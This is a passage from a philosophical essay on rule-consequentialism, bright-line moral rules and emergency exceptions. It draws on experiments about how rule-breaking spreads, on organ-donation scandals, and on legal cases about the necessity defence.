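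A rule-consequentialist has a further reason to condemn such attacks, which holds even if some of them might succeed. Large numbers of people now fear AI, and any one of them could throw a firebomb. If even one in a thousand wrongly decided that the time for violence had come and acted on it, a group of 5,000 would almost certainly include an attacker. A code that let each person decide would therefore produce attacks whether or not any attack could help.

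### Bright lines and private beliefs

Some consequentialists respond by adopting a few rules that they will not break even when breaking them seems likely to do good. The blogger Scott Alexander discusses these "deontological bars" in *What Deontological Bars?*, where his clearest example is the rule against assassinating elected leaders. Some gun-owner will always think a leader's policies will kill thousands of people, so without the rule every leader would face constant attempts. An assassin might be wrong about the consequences, but even a brilliant forecaster who was right should hold back. Far more people think they are brilliant forecasters than really are, and the only stable arrangement is for everyone who thinks so to refuse.

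Scott Alexander found it surprisingly hard to say which acts the prohibitions cover. "Act as if everyone would do the same" rules out assassination, but it also seems to require Ukraine to abolish its army, since the world would be better if every country did. He then tried "don't be the first to break a rule that generally works". This lets Ukraine keep its army, but it would also let him mislead his readers for a good cause, because many people already spread misinformation online. His best attempt was that people should not do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the rule against it has broken down so badly that following it would mean cooperating while an enemy takes advantage.

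He was not satisfied with this either. He thought honest bloggers should stay honest if they lose 10 per cent of their readers to dishonest ones, but he could not say how large a loss would change that. People who want to break a rule will also be quick to say that it has already collapsed. He thought the attempts to assassinate President Trump gave nobody a licence to retaliate, but he expected that some paranoid person would disagree.

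He wanted the bars to settle a dispute among people worried about AI. Some work with the AI companies they consider least irresponsible, and others see this as helping to build something that may end the world. Some campaign for a pause, and others fear this will attract violent people whom the organisers can't control. He tentatively concluded that neither side was crossing a line, but noticed that his reasoning might also excuse someone who became a concentration camp guard to be slightly less brutal than the others.

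One reply to him argued that a moral prohibition should refer to the beliefs of the person who acts. If a guest accidentally drops your glass, he hasn't broken your rule against deliberately smashing things. Likewise, someone who joins an AI company has not knowingly supported a dangerous project unless he believes it is dangerous. If you think his estimate of the danger is wrong, you should say so, rather than accuse him of breaking a prohibition that applies only to people who share your estimate.

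This is a fair account of blame, and it resembles Edwards's treatment of the hiker who misjudges the storm. As an account of the rules, it works only for some beliefs. The guest is mistaken about what he is doing, whereas an assassin who expects good results knows that he is killing someone. The reply allowed for this by saying that a person can cross a bar without believing that he has. But a bar against "supporting a company that will probably cause a catastrophe" contains a forecast, so it restrains only those who already accept the forecast. Another participant in that discussion objected that such rules exist to coordinate people with different beliefs and values, and must therefore apply even to someone whose beliefs imply that following the rule would be wrong.

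The same objection applies to permissions. "You may break in if you believe that something terrible is happening inside" gives the most freedom to people who most easily believe this. "You may break in to escape a deadly storm" also depends on the hiker's judgement, but he is judging snow and cold, and the cabin's owner would probably judge them the same way if she were standing beside him.

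## How far a violation weakens trust in rules

Both kinds of consequentialist assume that breaking a rule weakens trust to some degree. Act-consequentialists cite this loss to condemn a surgeon who might be found out, and rule-consequentialists cite it to keep the disaster clause narrow. How much trust is lost, and whether a well-meant violation weakens it at all, are questions of fact, but philosophers first tried to answer them by argument alone.

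### Hodgson's society of honest calculators

In *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), D. H. Hodgson argued that trust would collapse in a society where everybody judged each act by its consequences and everybody knew this. He thought this would happen even if nobody was biased or ever made a mistake.

Suppose a traveller in this society asks a stranger which of two roads leads to the hospital. The stranger wants the best outcome, which is for her to get there. He will tell the truth if he thinks she will believe him, and lie if he thinks she will disbelieve him and take the other road. But she will believe him only if she thinks he will tell the truth, which she knows depends on whether he thinks she will believe him. Because each would first need to know what the other will do, Hodgson concluded that the traveller would have no reason to believe the stranger, and that promises would fail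 for the same reason.

If the traveller takes the road the stranger names with probability q, she reaches the hospital with probability q when he tells the truth and 1 − q when he lies. Honesty is therefore better only if q is more than a half, and Hodgson's description of the society doesn't imply that it is.

Peter Singer replied in 1972 that most questions have one true answer and many false ones. Suppose there are five roads and q, the chance that the traveller believes the stranger, is a half. The truth gets her to the hospital half the time. A lie works only if she disbelieves it and picks the right road from the other four, which has a probability of ½ × ¼, or one in eight. So the stranger should tell the truth, and the traveller can work out that he will. Peped's *Summary* (2015) of the exchange, written for students, objects that some questions have only two answers, such as whether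 there is a late train on Mondays. Singer suggested rephrasing such questions to allow more answers, but adding the option that there is a late train and the moon is made of cheese wouldn't help, because both people would ignore it.

David Lewis gave a better reply in the same year. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, he thought Hodgson had tacitly assumed that the utilitarians in his example knew only the facts it stated. Real people know much more. If the traveller remembers that strangers have usually given her good directions, q is above a half, so honesty is the better policy. The stranger knows this, she knows that he knows it, and q rises further. Liberman (2020) argues similarly in *Consequentialism and Promises* that a useful convention of keeping promises gives people a reason to expect that others will keep theirs, so the reasoning is no longer circular.

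Adrian Piper, in *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, takes Hodgson's argument further and concludes that the idea of a society of openly act-utilitarian people is incoherent, because nobody in it could have valid expectations about anybody else. Perhaps such people could not have invented the convention of honesty from nothing, but they would not need to. If everyone in Britain became an act-consequentialist tonight, they would still remember tomorrow that people had mostly told the truth today.

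In a society of perfect act-utilitarians, promises are harder to account for than directions, because people are meant to keep a promise even if something slightly better turns up. Singer treated a promise as a sincere prediction. "I promise to drive you to the airport" would mean roughly "I expect that driving you will be best, taking into account that you are now relying on me." But according to Peped's summary, this is much less fixed than an ordinary promise. J. L. Mackie, who also rejected Hodgson's argument, accepted that promising would have only a limited role in such a society, because people normally use promises to compromise when they want different things, and perfect act-utilitarians would all want the same thing.

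Singer also argued that people have an extra reason to keep a promise, because each kept promise supports a valuable practice. That reason is real but small, since one broken promise does hardly any damage to the practice. Hodgson had anticipated a stronger version, in which people deliberately form a habit of keeping promises even when breaking them would do more good, and said that anyone who did this would have partly given up act-utilitarianism. In a passage Liberman quotes, Singer recommended habits of honesty and promise-keeping "unless there is a clear disutility in doing so" that outweighs the benefits of the practice. In everyday life, someone with these habits would be hard to tell apart from someone who had learned a rule with a disaster clause.

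The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists John Hospers and John Harsanyi with Hodgson among those who expected trust to break down, and Singer and Lewis among those who did not. Liberman thinks the replies have seriously weakened Hodgson's argument, and she is right. Perfect calculators who remember the past could trust each other's word. Hooker's worry about neighbours known to be biased is more realistic, but it depends on how people react, so only evidence can settle it.

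### What lost trust would look like

"Weakening trust in the rule" can mean several things, each of which would have different observable effects. Suppose a hiker has broken into a cabin in a mountain valley during a blizzard.

The simplest effect is Bentham's alarm, in which other owners hear about the break-in and become afraid. A survey could record this fear, but a better test would be whether owners who had heard the news bought stronger locks than similar owners who had not.

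If others imitated the hiker, there would be more break-ins by people who were in no danger. To test for this, researchers would need to compare the valley with others that had the same weather but where nobody had heard of the hiker. Counting break-ins in the valley before and after would not be enough, because a hard winter might cause both the hiker's break-in and the later ones.

Precedent works differently, through argument. Someone who is cold and tired but not in danger says "you let the hiker off", and the neighbours accept an excuse they would have rejected the year before. Researchers could test for this by asking people to judge the same borderline cases before and after a well-known exception. If people became more accepting of the weak cases as well as the strong ones, the exception would be spreading.

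Breaking the rule may also change the hiker's own habits, as Moore feared. W. D. Ross counted this among the harms of breaking a promise, along with the damage to the practice of promising. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to observe this change, since people who break one rule may have been less scrupulous to begin with. The effect must depend on the person. Liberman imagines a woman, Alyssa, who breaks casual promises so often that breaking one more won't change her habits.

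Finally, people may lose confidence in a whole institution, including its members who did nothing wrong. If this happened to hospitals, more patients would stay at home or refuse to donate organs. This is probably the most damaging kind of lost trust, because a whole population can act on it at once.

Losing trust in one person is much less serious than losing trust in a rule. David Hume thought that someone who breaks a promise risks never being trusted again. That is bad for the promise-breaker, but it may protect the rule, since it gives everyone else a reason to keep their word.

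### Graffiti, litter and a five-euro note

*The Spreading of Disorder* (Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg, 2008) reports the best-known experiments on how rule-breaking spreads. The researchers were testing the "broken windows" theory, which holds that visible disorder encourages more disorder and petty crime. They arranged public places in the Dutch city of Groningen so that people could see or hear that someone had broken one rule, then secretly watched whether those people broke a different one.

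In one experiment, researchers fastened a flyer from an invented sportswear shop to the handlebars of bicycles parked in an alley with no bins. The owners had to remove it to ride comfortably. When the walls were clean, 33 per cent dropped the flyer or hung it on another bicycle. When graffiti covered the walls, next to a sign forbidding it, 69 per cent did. In another experiment, they left shopping trolleys scattered around a car park and smeared the handles with petroleum jelly so that nobody would take them. In the last two experiments, an envelope with a visible €5 note stuck out of a mailbox.

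| Rule already broken | What people might then do | Orderly setting | Disorderly setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti in an alley | Drop a flyer | 33% of 77 | 69% of 77 |
| Bicycles locked to a fence | Use a forbidden entrance | 27% of 44 | 82% of 49 |
| Trolleys left in a car park | Drop a flyer | 30% of 60 | 58% of 60 |
| Illegal fireworks nearby | Drop a flyer | 52% of 50 | 80% of 46 |
| Graffiti on a mailbox | Steal €5 | 13% of 71 | 27% of 60 |
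| Litter around a mailbox | Steal €5 | 13% of 71 | 25% of 72 |

These are very large effects. Simple copying can't explain them, because people who saw graffiti did not paint graffiti. Keizer and colleagues also doubted that people had concluded they could get away with more, since the Groningen police generally tolerate littering but not theft. They suggested that most people want to act appropriately, but also want to avoid effort and gain money. When people see that others have not bothered to act appropriately, the first aim weakens and the other two guide their behavior instead. If this is right, any visible violation could make people less likely to follow unrelated rules.

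The theft results matter most but are the weakest. They come from about 9 thefts at the clean mailbox, 16 at the one with graffiti and 18 at the one with litter. For litter, the paper reports a test statistic of 3.545 and a 4.7 per cent probability that a difference that large would occur by chance if litter had no effect. The usual two-sided test puts that probability at about 6 per cent, just above the conventional 5 per cent limit. Wicherts and Bakker (2014), in *Broken windows, mediocre methods, and substandard statistics*, criticised the whole series for confounding factors, possible observer bias and the lack of a protocol for scoring behaviour.

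A much larger test in Seattle did not find the effect on theft. Lanfear (2017), in *Disorder in the Neighborhood*, describes how researchers left stamped envelopes containing a visible $5 bill on the pavement near mailboxes and watched 2,786 people go past. On some days they added litter and a signboard covered in graffiti. In clean surroundings 1.6 per cent of people stole the envelope, compared with 1.8 per cent in dirty ones. But the share who posted it fell from 10.0 to 6.2 per cent.

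*Disorder and Social Control*, by Lanfear, Matsueda and Beach, reports a larger set of results from the same project, covering 3,481 people. There were 28 thefts in each condition (1.6 per cent), and posting fell from 10.4 to 7.6 per cent. With so few thefts, the data can't rule out that disorder increased stealing by half, but they make the doubling found in Groningen very unlikely. The experiments were not identical, since an envelope on the ground looks lost, whereas one hanging out of a mailbox looks as if somebody has tried to post it.

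So disorder may make people less helpful without making them less honest. Lanfear also mentions the possibility that people are less likely to notice an envelope when there is rubbish around it.

The Seattle team also tested whether disorder stops people defending a rule. An actor blatantly dropped litter near a bin 576 times. Passers-by told the actor off 13 times in clean surroundings and 13 times in dirty ones. They threw the litter away themselves 17 times in clean surroundings and 10 times in dirty ones, but those numbers are too small to show much.

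Other research suggests that the effect is real but modest. Volker (2017), in *Revisiting Broken Windows*, collected data on 12,528 people from 84 field experiments in 33 neighbourhoods. The effect was smaller than Keizer and colleagues had found, and it varied with the neighbourhood and the person. Lanfear describes a German replication near two student dormitories that generally supported the Groningen results. But the effect on stealing disappeared when the envelope held €100 instead of €5, which suggests that a bit of graffiti does not lead people to commit crimes they regard as serious.

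The evidence from outside experiments is even weaker. An analysis of nearly 300 studies found little evidence that disorder in a neighbourhood causes crime (Northeastern University, 2019). Many of the studies ignored poverty and similar factors that could explain why disorder and crime occur together, according to Scholars Strategy Network's *How Broken Windows Do —and Do Not— Matter*. The strongest support came from surveys in which the same people described both the state of their street and their own troubles, and an anxious person may well exaggerate both.

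For emergencies, a bigger problem than the size of the effect is that every violation in these experiments was selfish, careless or pointless, as in most research on how rule-breaking spreads. Keizer and colleagues argue that disorder spreads because it shows that other people have stopped caring about what is appropriate. A hiker who breaks in but leaves an apology, an address and money for the window shows that he still cares a good deal. If they are right, his break-in should do little of this kind of damage, provided that people see the note. Otherwise, the next person to pass will probably assume that a thief broke the window.

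### Jumping the queue for a good reason

A study of queues gives some reason to doubt Moore's claim that onlookers will overlook what justified a violation. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) gave people short descriptions of somebody who wanted to skip a queue at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. There were 25 scenarios across the three places, and each participant judged those for one place. Of the 407 participants, the researchers kept the 301 who passed an attention check.

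Some of the queue-jumpers had urgent reasons. A diabetic needed sugar, someone was about to vomit, and a passenger's flight was leaving in 20 minutes. Others just wanted a sandwich, or had a flight in three hours. Participants said whether skipping the queue was acceptable. They also rated how it would affect the queue-jumper and the people waiting, and how everyone who came there would be affected if anybody in the same situation could skip the queue.

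People's acceptance of pushing in varied by degrees from one scenario to the next, and it didn't matter whether they rated the consequences before or after giving their verdict. This doesn't fit a simple rule against pushing in, which would have led them to reject nearly every case, or a rule with one exception, such as "you may skip the queue unless you want what everyone else is queuing for", which would have led them to accept some cases unanimously and reject the rest. Of all the ratings, the one about everyone in the same situation pushing in had the strongest link with the verdict, which fits the fishing-hook experiments on universalisation.

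This is encouraging for a code with a disaster clause. People seem able to tell real need from cheating without a list of exceptions, by considering what would happen if everyone in the same situation did the same. But the correlation doesn't show which judgment came first, since people who had already decided that the diabetic could go ahead may have played down the harm of letting all diabetics do so.

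Participants also knew more than people in a real queue would, because the researchers told them the man's reason and they had no cause to doubt it. Someone in the deli sees only a man walking to the front, who may be diabetic or just rude. If people learn that saying "I'm diabetic" always works, some rude people will start saying it falsely. People might also think the diabetic man was right and still start guarding their places, but the study measured whether they found an act acceptable, not whether they would trust the queue less afterwards.

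Researchers could better test the hiker's case by telling some cabin owners about a break-in by a freezing hiker who paid for the damage, telling others about a break-in by a thief, telling a third group nothing, and then comparing how much each group spent on locks. If the hiker's break-in led to as much spending as the thief's, Moore would be right about its indirect effects. If owners who heard about the hiker spent no more than those who were told nothing, a rule-consequentialist could assign a value close to zero to the assurance lost through this exception.

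### Trusting people who would sacrifice one

Psychologists have tested a different kind of distrust, based on what people say they would do. In *Inference of Trustworthiness From Intuitive Moral Judgments* (2016), Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett reported five studies using dilemmas such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to save five others. Participants learned how another person had judged the dilemma and then said how moral and trustworthy that person seemed. Some also played a trust game, in which one player chooses how much money to hand over, the sum grows, and the other decides how much to return.

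On the whole, people preferred those who refused to sacrifice one person to save others, and trusted them with more money. Approving of the sacrifice was enough to lose some trust, even though nobody in the experiment had pushed anyone. This supports the earlier suspicion that a secretly consequentialist surgeon has to hide her principles as well as her acts.

Everett and colleagues (2021) extended this work in *Moral Dilemmas and Trust in Leaders During a Global Health Crisis*, which surveyed about 24,000 people in 22 countries during the Covid-19 pandemic. People trusted leaders less if they would harm some citizens to save a greater number, but trusted them more if they wanted to help people in all countries equally instead of putting their own country first. The distrust seems to be aimed at people who are willing to use others. It cannot be a reaction to consequentialism in general,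 because both positions are typical of consequentialists.

That matches what most people think about the surgeon, but we can infer much less from it about the hiker. A person who says he would smash a window to survive a blizzard threatens nobody's safety, and people probably wouldn't trust him much less for saying so. Deciding what to do with a few coins in a game is also very different from deciding whether to see a doctor.

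### Organ donors after a scandal

Transplant scandals are a fairly close real-world parallel to the surgeon thought experiment. In the summer of 2012, news broke in Germany that doctors at several transplant centres had falsified medical records to make their patients look sicker, which moved those patients up the waiting list for livers. The doctors had not harmed any donors, and some may have told themselves that they were saving their patients' lives, but other people on the list had to wait longer.

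The number of deceased organ donors in Germany fell by 27 per cent in two years, from 1,200 in 2011 to 1,046 in 2012 and 876 in 2013, according to the national organ procurement foundation. A donor there typically provides about three organs, so 324 fewer donors meant nearly 1,000 fewer transplants a year. If lost trust caused even a third of the fall, the doctors' lies deprived far more patients of an organ than they can have helped.

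But the number of donors had already dropped from 1,296 in 2010 to 1,200 in 2011, before anyone knew about the false records. In *Decline in Organ Donation in Germany* (2018), Kevin Schulte and colleagues suggest that much of the problem lay inside hospitals. They estimated that the number of patients who could have become donors rose by about 14 per cent between 2010 and 2015, while hospitals contacted the procurement foundation about a smaller share of them, so fewer donations need not mean that more families refused. The scandal may also have made doctors wary of transplants. That would be a loss of trust too, but heavy workloads and poor organisation would produce the same figures. The best evidence of public distrust would be a sudden rise in refusals among the families hospitals did ask.

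The American case is nearer to what a patient would fear from Thomson's surgeon. In July 2025 the federal Health Resources and Services Administration published a review of 351 authorised donations that never went ahead at an organ procurement organisation serving Kentucky. The agency found worrying features in 103 of them, and said that at least 28 patients may not have been dead when staff began the procurement process. Press reports described patients who had shown signs of waking.

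In the week after the news coverage, an average of about 170 people a day removed themselves from the national donor register, roughly ten times as many as in the same week of 2024. The timing makes it hard to doubt that the reports caused this. The number of organs lost is much harder to estimate, because very few people die in circumstances that allow donation, and some of those who left may later have rejoined. Even without public fear, donor numbers could fall because staff who are anxious not to repeat the mistakes will call off more procurements. They would be right to do so when a patient shows signs of life.

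These cases support the claim that people react strongly when they think doctors might treat them as a source of organs. They don't show that the public would react the same way to every broken rule in a hospital. A nurse who forces open a locked cupboard to get a drug for a dying patient also breaks a rule, but hearing about her would probably make most people more willing to go to that hospital.

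## Whether the law should state the exception

The nurse who forces open a locked cupboard may reassure patients, but prosecutors could still charge her. Legislators who think she did the right thing still have to decide what to tell people in advance. They can write an exception into the criminal law, so that anyone can find out beforehand when a court will acquit. They can forbid the act without exception and rely on pardons or light sentences to spare people who had good reasons. Or they can teach the public a strict rule while judges quietly apply a more lenient one. The choice affects how many people break the law in false alarms, how many hesitate in real emergencies, and how much everyone else can rely on the law.

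### The necessity defence

Section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, which Morawetz quotes in *Justification*, gives a defence to people who believe they must break the law to avoid a greater evil. The defence is not available if the law already provides for the situation, or if the legislature plainly intended to rule it out. The person's belief settles only whether the act seemed necessary. According to vLex's *§ 22.05. Model Penal Code*, the judge or jury decides which evil was greater, so an animal lover can't win by claiming that a dog's life matters more than a man's.

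Judges in several English-speaking countries developed a narrower defence case by case, which lawyers call the common-law defence. The legal research company Alexi summarises the Canadian version.

| Requirement | Model Penal Code | Canadian common law |
|---|---|---|
| Imminence | Not a separate requirement | The peril must be clear and imminent |
| No lawful alternative | Follows from the word "necessary" | There must be no reasonable legal way out |
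| Lesser harm | The evil avoided must be greater than the evil the law exists to prevent | The harm done must be less than the harm avoided |
| No fault in creating the danger | Carelessness or recklessness removes the defence only for offences that people can commit carelessly or recklessly | The defence fails if the person's own conduct made the emergency clearly foreseeable |

Some states restored the imminence requirement when they adopted the Code's defence. Hawaii State Legislature's *Choice of evils* covers only an "imminent harm or evil". Imminence is useful because it is fairly easy to check and someone facing immediate danger seldom has time for a lawful remedy. But the danger may become imminent only when it is too late to act. Suppose a storm will last five days and the hiker will be too weak to force a door after the second day. He has to act on the first evening, when he isn't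 yet about to die. Requiring instead that he have no lawful alternative would screen out most false alarms without making him wait.

The rule about fault matters if the hiker never checked the forecast. Under the Code he could still use the defence against a charge of deliberately breaking the window. Delaware's statute, which appears in Pocket Law's *Justification — Choice of evils*, requires the emergency to arise through no fault of the defendant, so there he might lose the defence altogether. Delaware's rule gives people a reason to check the weather, but a hiker who ignores the risk of freezing to death is unlikely to worry about prosecution. Once the storm has started, the rule can only discourage him from breaking in to save his life.

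Few American legislatures have gone as far as the Code. Hoffheimer, in *Codifying Necessity*, found that the federal government and most states have refused to enact a necessity defence, and that the states with one restrict it heavily. Courts can recognise an unwritten defence, so a driver may have one even in a state without a statute. But he can't easily look it up, so the law loses much of the benefit Mill saw in defining an exception in advance.

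### Pardon for smugglers

In *R. v. Perka, Nelson, Hines and Johnson* (1984), a Supreme Court of Canada case, smugglers were taking marijuana from Colombia to Alaska when their ship developed mechanical trouble in bad weather. They made for the Canadian coast and ran aground. The captain feared the ship would capsize and ordered the crew to unload the cargo. Prosecutors charged the smugglers with importing drugs into Canada, and a jury acquitted them. The Supreme Court agreed that a new trial was needed because the trial judge had not told the jurors to consider whether the crew had a reasonable lawful alternative. It also held that the smugglers could plead necessity even though they were on a criminal voyage.

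In *Perka v The Queen*, Justice Brian Dickson, who wrote the main opinion, imagined an alpinist who breaks into a remote cabin to avoid freezing to death. The example is almost identical to Feinberg's, but Dickson reached a different conclusion. He wrote that "the act was wrong but it is excused" because the person had no realistic choice, so society pardons the alpinist without praising him. Dickson worried that if necessity were a justification, people could break any law that conflicted with what they saw as a higher value. Justice Bertha Wilson disagreed in a separate opinion and thought necessity could sometimes justify an act. According to *Necessity as a Justification*, both judges drew on the American theorist George Fletcher's account of justification and excuse.

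Calling the break-in an excused wrong might discourage imitators, but most people probably wouldn't notice so fine a difference. Treating necessity as an excuse also has a drawback. Dickson based the excuse on the idea that instincts, whether selfish or altruistic, leave a person no real choice. That describes a terrified driver better than a calm paramedic who weighs the risks and breaks a window to reach a patient. The paramedic's judgement is more likely to be right, and a good code should encourage her at least as much as the driver.

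Dickson's insistence on strict limits is easier to defend. A decision published by Nova Scotia Courts quotes those limits in the case of a Mr Pleau, who drove while impaired and pleaded necessity because his companion had fallen and gashed his head. A drunk driver endangers everyone on the road, so a court should ask whether an ambulance, a taxi or a sober neighbour was available before it accepts such a plea.

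### The cabin boy

The best-known argument against a stated exception comes from a murder case. In July 1884 Thomas Dudley, Edwin Stephens and another sailor had been adrift in an open boat for nearly three weeks with a cabin boy, Richard Parker. Dudley and Stephens killed Parker, and all three men fed on his body. A passing ship rescued them four days later. The jury found that the men would probably have died otherwise and that Parker, who was much weaker, would probably have died first. It left the judges to decide whether the killing was murder.

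In *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, five judges of the England and Wales High Court unanimously held that shipwrecked sailors who killed a cabin boy for food were guilty of murder. Lord Coleridge, the Lord Chief Justice, asked, "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" The men who would benefit from the killing had decided both that somebody had to die and who it should be, and they had chosen the youngest and weakest. Coleridge didn't call these men devilish, but he feared that the principle that necessity can justify killing would become a "legal cloak for unbridled passion and atrocious crime".

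The case was also a poor example of necessity. The men did not know when a ship would come. If one had arrived the next morning, they would have killed Parker for nothing. If Parker had died first, as the jury thought likely, they could have eaten his body without killing anyone, so the killing may have gained them very little time.

Drawing lots would answer part of Coleridge's objection. Suppose all four sailors would otherwise die. If they agree to kill one by lot and a ship then rescues the rest, each has a three in four chance of surviving, so all of them have reason to agree beforehand. But drawing lots can't show whether a killing is necessary yet. Mr Justice Grove, another judge, pointed out that if no ship came, the same argument would allow two of the three survivors to kill the third, and then the stronger of the last two to kill the other. Three people might then die to give the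 fourth a chance, which would reduce each sailor's chance of surviving from three in four to one in four. Men frightened of being next might also start killing early.

A rule-consequentialist has good reason to side with the court here. Sailors could hardly trust one another in a lifeboat if the law let the strong decide when to eat the weak, and nobody outside the boat could check the survivors' story. The argument is weaker against an exception for the driver or the hiker, who doesn't have to choose a victim. Coleridge nevertheless cited with approval the seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale, who held that in England a starving man who stole food was guilty of a capital crime.

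### The conjoined twins

More than a century later, in *Re A (Minors) (Conjoined twins)* (2000), the English Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined baby girls, although their parents refused consent and the operation would certainly kill the weaker twin at once. The girls were joined at the lower abdomen, and the weaker twin lived only because her sister's heart pumped blood to her through a shared artery. Doctors expected both to die within months if they stayed joined, but the stronger twin could probably live if they were separated.

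The three judges gave different reasons. Lord Justice Ward relied partly on an argument like self-defence, since the weaker twin was draining her sister's strength. Lord Justice Brooke relied on necessity and applied three conditions from the Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen. The act must be needed to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, it must go no further than reasonably necessary, and the harm it does must not be disproportionate to the harm avoided.

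Stephen himself had feared that people would too readily think such exceptions applied to them and would risk other people's lives. Brooke replied in *Re A (conjoined twins)* that such operations are extremely rare, and that doctors will nearly always have time to ask a court first. That answers Coleridge's question about who is to judge. Nobody had to choose a victim either, because the weaker twin could not survive whatever the surgeons did.

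Very few people are conjoined twins, so the decision gives ordinary patients no reason to avoid hospitals. It doesn't justify Thomson's surgeon in killing a healthy patient who would live if left alone. Requiring prior approval would be useless in a blizzard, but it is an excellent condition for any exception that allows killing when there is time to seek approval.

### Paying for the dock

If the criminal law makes an exception for emergencies, the owner of damaged property need not bear the loss. On 27 November 1905 the steamship Reynolds was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a violent storm began. The crew kept the ship tied to the dock and replaced each line that broke. Waves threw the ship against the dock and did $500 of damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910), the majority of the Supreme Court of Minnesota agreed that leaving would have been very unwise but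 held that the shipowner had to pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship by keeping it where it damaged the dock. They compared the captain to a starving man who may take food without guilt but should pay for it when he can.

Two judges dissented, arguing that the damage was an unavoidable accident and that anyone who builds a dock and contracts with ships accepts the risk of storms. That is reasonable for docks, because their owners can charge enough to cover storm damage. It is less persuasive for the cabin, whose owner has no contract with the hiker and receives no fee.

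Making the person who benefits pay also gives him a reason to act sensibly. Suppose leaving the dock would create a 10 per cent chance of losing a $50,000 ship. The expected loss is $5,000, so the owner would rather stay and pay $500 for damage to the dock. If staying would wreck a dock worth $6,000, he does better to leave, which is also better overall if nobody's life is at risk. Unlike the prisoner's lost years in the debate about punishment as a tax, the money goes to the person who suffered the loss.

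The Minnesota judges also discussed *Ploof v. Putnam*, a Vermont case in which a family tied their boat to a private dock during a storm and the owner's servant untied it. The Vermont court held that the family had not trespassed and that the dock's owner was liable for their losses. The ruling fits Feinberg's view of the cabin better than Dickson's. If the hiker's break-in were merely an excused wrong, it would be hard to explain why the owner may not throw him back into the snow. Together the two cases suggest that the owner must let the stranger shelter and the stranger must pay for the damage. Christie would reject the duty to pay where a life was at stake.

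### Mercy afterwards

Coleridge thought judges should leave mercy to the Queen when the law was too severe on particular people. The court sentenced Dudley and Stephens, who had suffered terribly, to death, and the Crown reduced the sentence to six months' imprisonment. The legal ban on killing the innocent remained absolute.

Uncertainty about mercy may do some good in lifeboat killings, since a sailor who can't count on a pardon has more reason to wait another day, but it does harm in the driver's case. Suppose 1,000 drivers a year have a dying passenger, and 50 of them keep to the speed limit because the law states no exception. If one in five of those 50 passengers dies because of the delay, the strict law causes ten deaths a year. It is worth having only if it prevents more than ten other deaths by deterring people from speeding over imaginary emergencies. Mercy also tends to favour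 defendants who attract public sympathy, and if officials grant it regularly, people will come to expect it. The exception will then exist in practice, but without clear limits.

The legal scholar Oren Gross proposed a version of this approach for governments in *Chaos and Rules* (2003). He argued that officials facing a catastrophe may sometimes act outside the law if they openly admit what they have done. Citizens or their representatives then judge the act. They may approve it by re-electing the official, passing a law that protects him from liability or refusing to convict him, or they may remove him from office, sue him or send him to prison. Walzer's politician with dirty hands would have to admit that he ordered torture and wait for the public's judgment.

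Gross wanted to keep emergency powers out of ordinary law because governments tend to retain them after the danger has passed. He also thought officials who risked punishment would act only when they were sure the emergency was serious. Thomas Jefferson came close to this procedure in 1807. After a British warship attacked an American frigate while Congress was in recess, Jefferson bought military supplies without its authority, then told Congress about the purchases and asked it to approve them.

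David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher at the University of Toronto, objected that Gross's proposal gives up on governing emergencies by law. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), he argued that legislators and judges should work together to keep emergency measures under legal control. If the legislature approves an illegal act afterwards, it brings the abuse into the law that Gross hoped to keep free of such abuses. A frightened public is also likely to judge these acts poorly, especially when the victims belong to an unpopular minority. Gross can reply that the same public elects the legislators who would write Dyzenhaus's emergency laws, and that judges often defer to governments in wartime.

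Dyzenhaus's argument about trust is stronger. Gross's plan depends on officials confessing, but they have strong reasons to keep quiet or claim that they acted lawfully. After the attacks of September 2001, lawyers in the United States Justice Department wrote secret memos arguing that brutal interrogations were legal. Even when officials do confess, the people they have harmed can rely only on the sympathy of voters who may be glad of what the officials did. Jefferson's purchases are a much easier case, because they hurt nobody in particular and Congress could work out how much they cost.

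### One rule for citizens and another for judges

In 1984 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen described an arrangement that seems to combine strict deterrence with mercy. He distinguished *conduct rules*, for how the public should behave, from *decision rules*, for how officials should treat people who have broken the conduct rules. He imagined a world of "acoustic separation", in which the public can't hear the decision rules. People would hear only that they must never commit a crime under threat, so they would resist threats as firmly as they could. Judges would be told to excuse anyone whom an ordinary person could not have expected to resist.

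The same arrangement could work for emergencies. Citizens would learn never to break into a building, and judges would quietly acquit hikers who had to. A driver who hoped for leniency would not know of any exception to exploit. Dan-Cohen recognised that no real society separates the two audiences completely, but he thought partial separation helped to explain existing law. For example, a vague or technical defence may be clear enough for a judge to apply without encouraging the public to rely on it.

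Under this arrangement, a law-abiding hiker may believe what the authorities have taught him, stay outside the cabin and die, although every judge in the country would have acquitted him for breaking in. People who know lawyers or have been in court before would be the first to learn the real rule. Once the secret came out, people might doubt other strict rules, including ones that judges do enforce strictly. The arrangement also fails Hooker's publicity condition, because nobody could openly teach both rules to everyone.

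Publishing different rules for citizens and officials avoids most of these problems. English police, for instance, have published guidance saying that they usually don't penalise drivers who are only slightly over the speed limit. Drivers can read this guidance, and the speed limit still gives them a definite speed to stay under.

English juries come closer to acoustic separation. Jurors can, without risking punishment, acquit a defendant who has no legal defence, but judges do not tell them so. In 2024 a High Court judge refused to let the government pursue a contempt case against Trudi Warner, a retired social worker who had stood outside a climate trial with a placard about this power. Such acquittals can spare people from a harsh law, but a defendant can't rely on one, and juries with different sympathies may treat similar defendants differently.

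### Climate protest in court

Climate protesters have recently tested the necessity defence. In January 2022, Breen and Murray took part in highway blockades in British Columbia to make the government stop the clear-cutting of old-growth forests. They compared themselves to Dickson's alpinist and argued that everyone is now trapped in the storm (The Tyee, 2024). The trial judge, Lamperson, let them call expert witnesses, including the philosopher Kimberley Brownlee, who testified that civil disobedience strengthens the rule of law (The Tyee, 2024).

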